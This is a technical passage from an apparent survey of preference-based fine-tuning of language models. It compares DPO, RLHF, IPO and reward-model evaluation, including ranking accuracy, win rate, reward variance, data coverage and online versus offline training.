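In the example, βc is 2, so the loss would have to fall to 0.127. At 0.371, it has made a little over half of that drop, and the ranking is still wrong. The required loss shrinks quickly as c grows. The last column of the table below shows σ(−m), the factor that sets how strongly a pair influences training in Im and Li's equation. It starts at 0.5 for every pair.

| c | Loss needed to correct the ranking (β = 0.1) | Influence of the pair at that point |
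|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When the reference model is badly wrong about a pair, the pair loses nearly all its influence before the policy's ranking changes. This affects long answers most, because small differences per token add up. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones tended to have clearer preferences.

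The same condition makes a correct ranking hard to lose. If the reference model already favours the preferred answer by 20, the policy keeps the right ranking until the loss on that pair rises above 2.127. The average loss over a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how many pairs the policy ranks correctly.

Better optimisation would not always fix this. If a share α of raters prefers y⁺, the ideal policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

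log( π⋆(y⁺ | x) / π⋆(y⁻ | x) ) = (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) ) − c.

With c = 20 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy is more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one only if more than 88% of raters prefer it. If 80% prefer it, the ideal policy is about 460 times more likely to write the rejected answer.

### How rarely training changes a ranking

Chen and colleagues used this formula to compare four models released in 2023 and 2024 with what ideal training would have achieved. The models were Zephyr 7B DPO, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. The pairs came from the AlpacaFarm validation set. The ideal depends on β, so the table gives the range of the four models' median ideal values over several choices of β.

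| | Actual ranking accuracy | Median ideal ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability divided by length | 53–54% | 73–98% |
| Log-probability as it stands | 40–42% | 93–99% |

Guessing would give 50%. The lower figures fall below that partly because preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. The gap between the actual and ideal figures may overstate how badly training failed, since the four models may have learned from preferences quite different from those in AlpacaFarm.

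A second experiment avoids that objection by measuring rankings on the training pairs themselves. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They then sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly before and after training. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, which is when a developer would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's incorrect rankings. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

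Supervised fine-tuning of the reference model on the preferred answers first also hardly raised ranking accuracy. This makes sense, since the model is never trained to treat the rejected answers as worse.

A model with low ranking accuracy can still be good. All four released models were popular chat assistants, and a model can rank a dataset's answers wrongly but write good answers that appear in no dataset.

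### What happens to win rate

Chen and colleagues tracked both ranking accuracy and the quality of a model's own answers while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. They measured quality by having the model answer 500 of the training prompts and computing win rates with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in training. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline.

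Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's influence on the loss by multiplying its term, c, by a weight between 0 and 2. Ordinary DPO uses a weight of 1. At a weight of 0, the reference model drops out and the policy ranks a pair correctly as soon as the loss falls below 0.693, which makes the pairs easier to fit. But ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only where the reference model had a strong influence. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it directly, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

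A larger study came to a similar conclusion about reward accuracy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three training losses, which treat the margin m differently:

| Method | Loss on a pair | Effect of a growing margin |
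|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | The loss always falls, but ever more slowly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss falls until m = 1, then rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss falls until m = 1, then stays at zero |

GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no discernible relation for any of the three methods. Training loss was no better a guide to win rate, whereas in pretraining a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

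The two studies may be describing the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found that win rate first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. If reward accuracy keeps rising throughout, a model that has trained too little and one that has trained too much can have the same win rate but quite different accuracies. A plot of win rate against accuracy for many models would then show no overall trend, even though win rate rises and then falls within each run.

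### A lower loss with a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath show that the mismatch remains without small models, noisy judges or limited data, any of which could explain the results above. In their example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 93% of the time. The setup favors DPO because each pair contains one answer from the current policy and one from the starting model, and the loss uses the judge's exact probabilities. The table shows four policies that training could in principle produce, with β = 1. Reward accuracy weights the three possible pairs equally.

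| Model | Probability of A, B, C | DPO loss | Reward accuracy | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.693 | – | 50% |
| Policy 1 | 10%, 60%, 30% | 0.686 | 67% | 51% |
| Policy 2 | 80%, 0.1%, 19.9% | 0.860 | 67% | 78% |
| Policy 3 | 60%, 7%, 33% | 0.588 | 67% | 69% |
| Policy 4 | 56%, 43%, 1% | 0.638 | 100% | 71% |

(For policies 1 and 2, the paper prints losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 0.54 and 0.67. Those figures do not follow from its stated probabilities. The table gives the values that do, and they support the same conclusion.)

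Policy 2 writes the best answer 80% of the time and has by far the highest win rate, but it also has the highest loss. This is because DPO uses the difference between two implicit rewards to predict how often the judge will prefer one answer to the other. Policy 2's rewards imply that A beats B 99.98% of the time (the true rate is 90%) and that B beats C only 0.4% of the time (the true rate is 60%). These two errors account for about three quarters of its loss, but they have little effect on its win rate because it almost never writes B.

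DPO would not normally lead to policy 2, because policy 2 has a higher loss than the starting model. Policies 3 and 4 are a fairer comparison, because both improve on the starting loss. Policy 3 has the lower loss, but it also has the lower win rate and is slightly further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.87 against 0.86. Its lower loss therefore does not reflect a better trade-off between quality and closeness to the starting model. The differences are small, and an example like this cannot show how often the problem occurs in practice. It does support Zhang and Ranganath's advice to choose between saved versions of a DPO model by win rate rather than validation loss.

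### Recognising a correct answer without being able to write one

The most extreme gap between judging answers and writing them comes from a puzzle about Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one in a large network can be extremely hard. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from networks that had at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Each prompt described a network. The preferred answer listed its points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer listed them in an order that did not.

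Razin, Lin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on these pairs, once as an explicit reward model and once as an implicit one. Both models ranked every training pair correctly. On new networks, the explicit model reached 98.0% accuracy and the implicit one 99.3%. Yet when the researchers asked the implicit model to write a cycle itself, it produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had seen in training.

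Their theorem explains how this is possible. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(m/β) and then rescales all probabilities to add up to one. Every correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly m higher than every incorrect answer, so reward accuracy is perfect on every possible pair. But the total probability of writing a correct answer has grown by at most a factor of exp(m/β), which is about 3,000 when m = 0.8 and β = 0.1. If the reference model wrote a correct cycle once in a trillion attempts, the trained model would write one about once in 335 million. Perfect accuracy requires even less improvement than this, because any positive margin is enough to rank a pair correctly.

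Razin, Lin and colleagues tested a popular explanation for why implicit reward models often rank new answers worse than explicit ones, which is that implicit models have the harder task of learning to write good answers as well as recognise them. The experiment counts against this explanation because the implicit model did slightly better without learning to write good answers. They attribute implicit models' usual disadvantage to a reliance on specific wording.

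Most requests to a chat assistant are much easier than finding a Hamiltonian cycle. If the reference model already writes a good answer 20% of the time, multiplying the probability of every good answer by 3,000 and rescaling raises that to 99.9%. A clear margin would therefore greatly improve answers to ordinary requests if it held for every answer the model might write, but the accuracy figure covers only the answers in the pairs.

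### Do explicit reward models avoid the problem?

The condition that Chen and colleagues derived for DPO does not apply to an explicit reward model, because that model's score does not depend on the reference model's probabilities. RLHF also trains the policy on its own answers, so one might expect a more accurate reward model to produce a better policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that it need not. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model places answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. If nearly everything the policy writes gets about the same score, training has almost nothing to work with. Reward variance measures this spread:

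reward variance = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ],

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. A reward model can put all answers in the perfect order and still have a tiny variance, if it gives large differences only to answers that the policy almost never writes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, so in their experiments they put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them. In the other direction, a reward model that gets nearly every pair wrong can train a policy quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

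To test this, they trained Pythia 2.8B with several reward models, using a strong reward model called ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made another by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models.

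| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a less accurate reward model beat training on ArmoRM's own scores, even though ArmoRM's scores were also used to judge the results. After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation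 of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and including the squeezed one lowers the correlation for accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues note that accuracy can look like a better predictor with a different selection of models.

Zhang and Ranganath found a similar result when they replaced the learned reward model in RLHF, which ranked about 82% of pairs correctly, with the exact judge they later used to compute win rates. The policy trained with the exact judge had a lower win rate than ordinary RLHF on two datasets at all four values of β. On one dataset at β = 0.1, for instance, it won 50% of comparisons with its starting model, while ordinary RLHF won 69%. The exact judge scored each answer against a single random answer from the starting model, which may have made its signal noisier. They conclude that optimising the target successfully mattered more than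 the target's quality.

No single reward model is also best for all policies. Razin, Wang and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best choice changed from one policy to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest rise in true reward.

### What benchmark scores predict

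Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a public benchmark. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top-ranked reward models, scores on the RewardBench benchmark correlate negatively with the quality of policies after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor, mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. For most questions, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, each model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its results in best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the common reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. In this test, benchmark scores distinguished poor reward models from the rest, but not decent ones from good ones. Reward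 models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores gave poor results when used in PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than a Tulu model, even though both descend from the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different collection of prompts than the one used in PPO. This second drop is a case of prompt shift within the training process. A reward model may rank benchmark pairs well and still give poor guidance on the prompts used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe of a top reward model to one's own model rather than simply downloading that reward model.

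Newer reward models often write out their reasons before choosing an answer, which can show that a correct choice was made for unsound reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within one point of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasons behind the correct verdicts. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, such as praising an answer for its bullet points when its real advantage was empathy. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 40%.

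Across all of Lai and colleagues' reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. When a verdict counted only if the reasons were also right, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96, though this higher figure depends heavily on the extreme cases. Training Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone lowered the stricter score from 44.5% to 40.1% on HelpSteer3, yet the resulting policy averaged 59.4 on eight benchmarks, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy trained with the original model. Training the reward model on its reasons as well raised the average to 61.7. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the reward models' reasons against them, so the stricter score partly measures agreement with Gemini.

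### Why some ranking errors do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but their effects on training differ. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy in which each answer has its own adjustable score. Training changes that score at the rate

π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward ).

Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 30%, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's score grows at a rate of 0.0144 and the mediocre answer's at 0.372, about 26 times as fast, because the policy writes the mediocre answer more often. The policy can then keep favoring the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that mistakenly gave the mediocre answer −1 would rank some pairs wrongly, but it would lead the policy to the best answer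 sooner.

Other errors make almost no difference. If the policy hardly ever writes an answer, a wrong score for it barely affects training. A wrong score also usually matters little if it is still below the average, since training will make the answer less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues used this to define a modified accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward. They tested it on four small language models, training each with 13 reward models on UltraFeedback prompts and again using ArmoRM as the judge. The modified accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version had a correlation above 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative, so the theory of which errors matter has not yet produced a reliable test.

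### When accuracy is still informative

Accuracy is most useful when the reward model only has to choose among finished answers. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. The correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found fits this, although their 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much lower correlations for three benchmarks of individual users' preferences. Their rankings of reward models had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.26 with the rankings from best-of-N sampling, and 0.03 to 0.37 with those from PPO.

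In reinforcement learning, low accuracy in a reward model predicts a poor policy more reliably than high accuracy predicts a good one. Malik and colleagues describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and their weakest reward models produced weaker policies. Accuracy also matters more the longer training runs. In experiments by Razin, Wang and colleagues, high variance helped early on, but with enough training the less accurate reward models stopped improving the policy sooner, and some could make it worse. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

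For DPO, results from Chen and colleagues suggest that ranking accuracy is a reasonable guide to win rate while the policy is still close to the reference model. Nobody has established how far the policy can move before this stops being true, so developers have to check win rates during training.

It also matters whose answers are used to test a reward model's accuracy. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was 13 points more accurate than the one trained on the policy's own answers when tested on UltraFeedback, but 7 points less accurate when tested on the policy's answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on the first kind of answer but not the second were poor at training policies. An accuracy test is therefore more informative if it uses answers from the current policy, and the developer has to repeat it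 as training changes what the policy writes.

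## Responses that the preference data never compares

A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, but a preference dataset usually compares only two. DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. If training halves the probability of both responses, the margin stays the same and so does the loss. Because probabilities must add up to one, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, whether good or bad.

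### Three responses and two comparisons

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses. The data contain two contradictory comparisons: y₁ beats y₂ in one, and y₂ beats y₁ in the other. Neither includes y₃. If m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the average loss is

½ · ( −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ),

which has its minimum of 0.693 at m = 0. When the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability, m is zero for every policy that does so too. Suppose the reference model writes each of them 49.5% of the time and y₃ 1% of the time.

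| Policy's probability of y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.693 | 0.01 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.693 | 3.2 |
| 0.5%, 0.5%, 99% | 0.693 | 4.5 |

The loss is undefined at exactly (0, 0, 1), where it would involve the logarithm of zero, but a policy can get arbitrarily close to that point without raising the loss. RLHF would score these policies differently, because it averages its KL penalty over the policy's own responses and so penalizes a policy that mostly writes y₃.

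The contradictory labels are needed only to give DPO's loss a minimum. IPO's loss has a minimum even for a single pair, and infinitely many policies reach that minimum too.

Real preference data also leaves almost all possible responses uncompared. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained their summarisers on 92,000 comparisons, each of which constrains one difference between two responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ different texts of fifty tokens. Even if raters compared many responses to one prompt, their choices would fix only the differences among those responses. Scaling the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor would leave every margin unchanged. So if the loss has a minimum and some response is missing from the data, the loss has infinitely many minima, including some that give the missing response a high probability.

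To see where training moves probability in practice, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues built a decision tree that imitates writing one token at a time. The policy, a small recurrent neural network, chooses one of three branches three times in a row, which gives 27 possible paths. They trained it with SFT on three paths, then on a single preference pair of two of those paths. At each of three values of β, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to a few paths outside the pair. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as expected if the loss has many equally good solutions. The researchers used a single pair to exaggerate the effect, so the experiment can't show how large it is in a language model trained on thousands of pairs.

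### What shared parameters change

A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same weights, so training on two responses also changes its probabilities for the rest. The counting argument leaves this out because it lets each response's probability vary independently. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which sharing weights leads to the right answer. Each response has two features, and the policy's score for a response is a weighted sum of them. The last column shows the ideal policy for β = 1, starting from a reference model that writes each response a third of the time.

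| Response | Features | In the data | True reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 0.01% |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | Yes | 5.5 | 1.1% |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | No | 10 | 98.9% |

(The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make y₃ the worst response. The table uses the order that its conclusion requires.)

The model can learn from enough comparisons of y₁ and y₂ that y₂ is better by 4.5. The features of y₂ lie halfway between those of y₁ and y₃, so the model can infer that y₃ is better than y₂ by another 4.5. Training then correctly lowers the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ and raises the probability of y₃, even though y₃ was never compared.

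Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO and an online method both raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. They then gave each of 500 responses its own independent score and compared only half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the comparisons contained no information about how good those responses were.

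A real network is much closer to the first simulation than to the second, which weakens the counting argument considerably. But shared parameters only ensure that the model extrapolates, and it can extrapolate wrongly. The network in the tree experiment also shared its weights across paths, yet it still moved probability to paths that nothing in the data supported.

For an unseen prompt, the effect of training depends entirely on such extrapolation, as in Im and Li's analysis.

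### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the responses in a dataset represent those that a policy might write. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model π₀ wrote the responses in the pairs, and they measure coverage by the largest value of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the probability of a response under the policy π divided by its probability under the reference model. If the policy writes a response 10% of the time and the reference model writes it one time in a million, the ratio is 100,000. Global coverage means the ratio stays below a constant C_global for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every possible response a reasonable probability. Local coverage is a weaker condition that limits the ratio to C_local only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

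They show that DPO can fail without global coverage, using these premises:

1. The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward is bounded.
2. DPO learns the reward well on the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error of at most ε.
3. The reference model writes y₁ and y₂ but never y₃, so global coverage fails.

Suppose that the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε. This satisfies the second premise, and the margin between them is exactly right. But the policy gives the two responses only exp(−√ε / β) times the probability they should have. With β = 0.1 and √ε = 0.1, that factor is 37%, so the policy generates y₃ the other 63% of the time. Since the reference model never generates y₃, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy is infinitely bad under the RLHF objective.

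For RLHF, Song and colleagues add the premise that the reward model's scores always lie between −M and M. Leaving the reference model unchanged incurs no penalty and earns at least −M, while no policy can earn more than M. The best policy therefore can't pay a penalty larger than the difference, which means that

KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ≤ 2M / β.

RLHF then needs coverage only within that distance of the reference model. Its shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C_local · √ε, compared with C_global · √ε for DPO when global coverage holds. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

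This argument depends heavily on the premise that scores are bounded. RLHF also applies its reward model to responses that no rater compared, and the reward model has no more data on y₃ than DPO has. Suppose it wrongly scores y₃ one point above y₁ and y₂. If the reference model writes y₃ 1% of the time, the ideal RLHF policy with β = 0.1 writes it more than 99% of the time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can fail as badly as DPO if scores have no limit, and they defend the premise by noting that developers usually clip or normalise rewards. Even so, the limit on the KL divergence is loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, it allows a divergence of 40, at which the policy typically makes its responses about 10¹⁷ times more probable than the reference model does.

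The argument against DPO also has gaps. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so the ratio is extremely large but not infinite. And the proof shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the premises, not that training would produce one.

Song and colleagues use this theory to propose a remedy called HyPO. It keeps DPO's loss on the pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on responses that the policy generates during training, which need no labels. In tests on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO (50.5% against 44.4%) and a lower KL divergence (49 against 69). With Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On the summaries, however, HyPO still had a lower win rate than full online RLHF. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory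 may not explain all the benefits of online training.

### Online and offline training on the same pairs

In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses and learns from judgements of them, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Online training usually gives better results, which is surprising when the judgements come from a reward model trained on the same pairs that the offline method uses.

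In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested five explanations for this gap. They used an 11-billion-parameter model instead of human raters to label the training pairs and judge the results. The main policies and the preference model that guided online training each had 770 million parameters. Online and offline training both used the IPO loss, so they differed only in where the responses came from. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online policies generally had higher win rates on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned the settings only for offline training.

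| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more responses | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies rank responses less accurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Preference models ranked better, but accuracy hardly correlated with win rate among offline policies |
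| Losses based on contrasts are to blame | Train with SFT on the better response of each pair | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed, but slowly |

Offline training on the saved data in their original order reproduces the online run because the policy goes through the same updates. Shuffling the data removed most of the advantage, even though it kept every response and label. A plausible reason is that online training corrects mistakes as they arise. When the policy drifts towards a bad response, it soon generates that response and gets a low score for it. An offline policy drifts in a different direction, so its mistakes may be missing from the saved data, which record those of another policy.

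Coverage may still be part of the explanation. The shuffled data cover only what one online policy wrote, which is far less than global coverage. When Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with SFT on the better response, training on the shuffled data matched online training. With IPO, it came closer to matching online training as the policies grew, on two of three datasets. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in today's much larger models than it did in these experiments.

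Offline training benefited most from data close to the policy's starting point. Pairs worked better when the SFT model had written at least one of the two responses, but neither higher quality nor a larger contrast between the responses helped by itself. The match doesn't have to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm. In practice, a developer can collect responses from the current policy in batches, train on them, and repeat.

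Online training also has trouble with unfamiliar responses. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original pairs, so new responses are less useful if the preference model is never trained on new labels. Their results cover unseen responses to familiar prompts, and they did not study generalisation to new prompts.

### Does online training add information?

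In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a policy's own responses contain no new human preferences. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if their reward models can represent exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The proof does not require coverage, but it is compatible with the result of Song and colleagues, who find a difference between the two methods by placing a bound on explicit reward models that implicit rewards lack.

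In experiments, online training still did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both online and offline. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

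Better control of the distance from the reference model could not explain the whole gap, because both versions used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. The researchers favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from limited data. Online training then searches only among policies that do well by a simple standard.

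This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to write as to judge, and online training added about one point at most. But the coverage explanation predicts the same result, because there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so the preference pairs cover them much better. Second, they scored ordinary summaries by their word overlap with a hidden human-written one, and online training gave no improvement. Coverage does not predict this as readily, since the summaries were of normal length. However, a reward model without access to the human-written summary may be too inaccurate to help, regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues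 is also evidence against a simple version of the explanation that judging is easier than writing.

### Why on-policy training stays near the starting model

A policy's own responses may carry no new information about human preferences, but they show what the model already tends to write. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training stays close to the starting model for this reason.

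Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one way 40% of the time and in another way 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 50%. Training on only the correct samples produces a policy that uses the two ways 80% and 20% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. SFT on a dataset that always uses the second way gives the same accuracy but a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct policy, although the proof requires a simplified class of policies and some regularity conditions.

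They tested the idea by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measuring how much it lost on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning preserved the old scores almost completely, even without a KL penalty, while SFT lowered them as it improved the new skill. The KL divergence on the new task predicted the loss on the old ones fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. In a small image-classification experiment, the figure was 96%. (These figures use the divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty.)

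A comparison of four methods on the science questions helps isolate the cause:

| Method | Source of the training responses | Learns from wrong answers | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | The policy | Yes | Small |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers only | The policy | No | Small |
| SimPO, a preference loss with no reference model | Fixed dataset | Yes | Large |
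| SFT | Fixed dataset | No | Large |

At the same accuracy on the new task, how far the policy moved depended on the source of the responses, and learning from wrong answers had little effect on that movement. SimPO behaved like SFT, which suggests that a pairwise loss alone does not preserve a model's other abilities. The comparison did not include DPO, whose reference model might have reduced the movement.

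SFT can also provide this benefit. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the closest fully correct distribution and trained on it with SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. They do not know why a large change on the new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for much larger models. Still, their results are some of the most direct evidence that on-policy data help on unfamiliar prompts, because the six benchmarks were unrelated to the training tasks.

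### Changing the objective

On-policy training takes more compute than training on a fixed dataset, so researchers have also tried to make the offline loss safer. The simplest change is to add an SFT term that rewards high probability on the preferred responses. In the three-response example, y₁ and y₂ are each preferred once, so this term favors the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) over every other policy with the same DPO loss.

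Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, discourages large changes in probability. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty behind DPO is too weak to prevent overfitting. With z = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), they replace DPO's implicit reward, β · log z, with

β · ( z + log z ).

The additional z penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. With β = 0.1, a response with an implicit reward of 1 has become about 22,000 times more probable under DPO's formula, but only about 8 times more probable under the new one.

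χPO makes the extreme policies easier to rule out, although the tie in the three-response example remains because equal values of z for y₁ and y₂ still give a margin of zero. In the policy that writes y₃ 99% of the time, the implicit reward of y₃ exceeds that of y₁ by 0.9 under DPO and by 10.8 under χPO. If true rewards never differ by more than 2, for example, this policy is ruled out under χPO but not under DPO.

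Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every possible policy. For a policy π⋆ that one would like to match, the relevant quantity is

C⋆ = average over prompts of Σ π⋆(y | x)² / π_data(y | x),

where the sum runs over all responses and π_data is the distribution that the responses in the pairs came from. If π⋆ always writes one particular response and the data contain it 1% of the time, C⋆ is 100, however poorly the data cover everything else. The guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. This is often false, since many developers train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they can't obtain.

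*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption with a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the pairs into separate parts and trains a DPO-like model on each. It then gives every response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, apart from a correction factor, and rescales the results. Suppose two models each give a good response a probability of 30%. The first gives unseen response A 69% and unseen response B 1%, and the second does the reverse. The combined policy writes the good response about 94% of the time. The method offers no protection when all the models make the same mistake, which is a real risk if they start from the same weights and learn from similarly biased labels.

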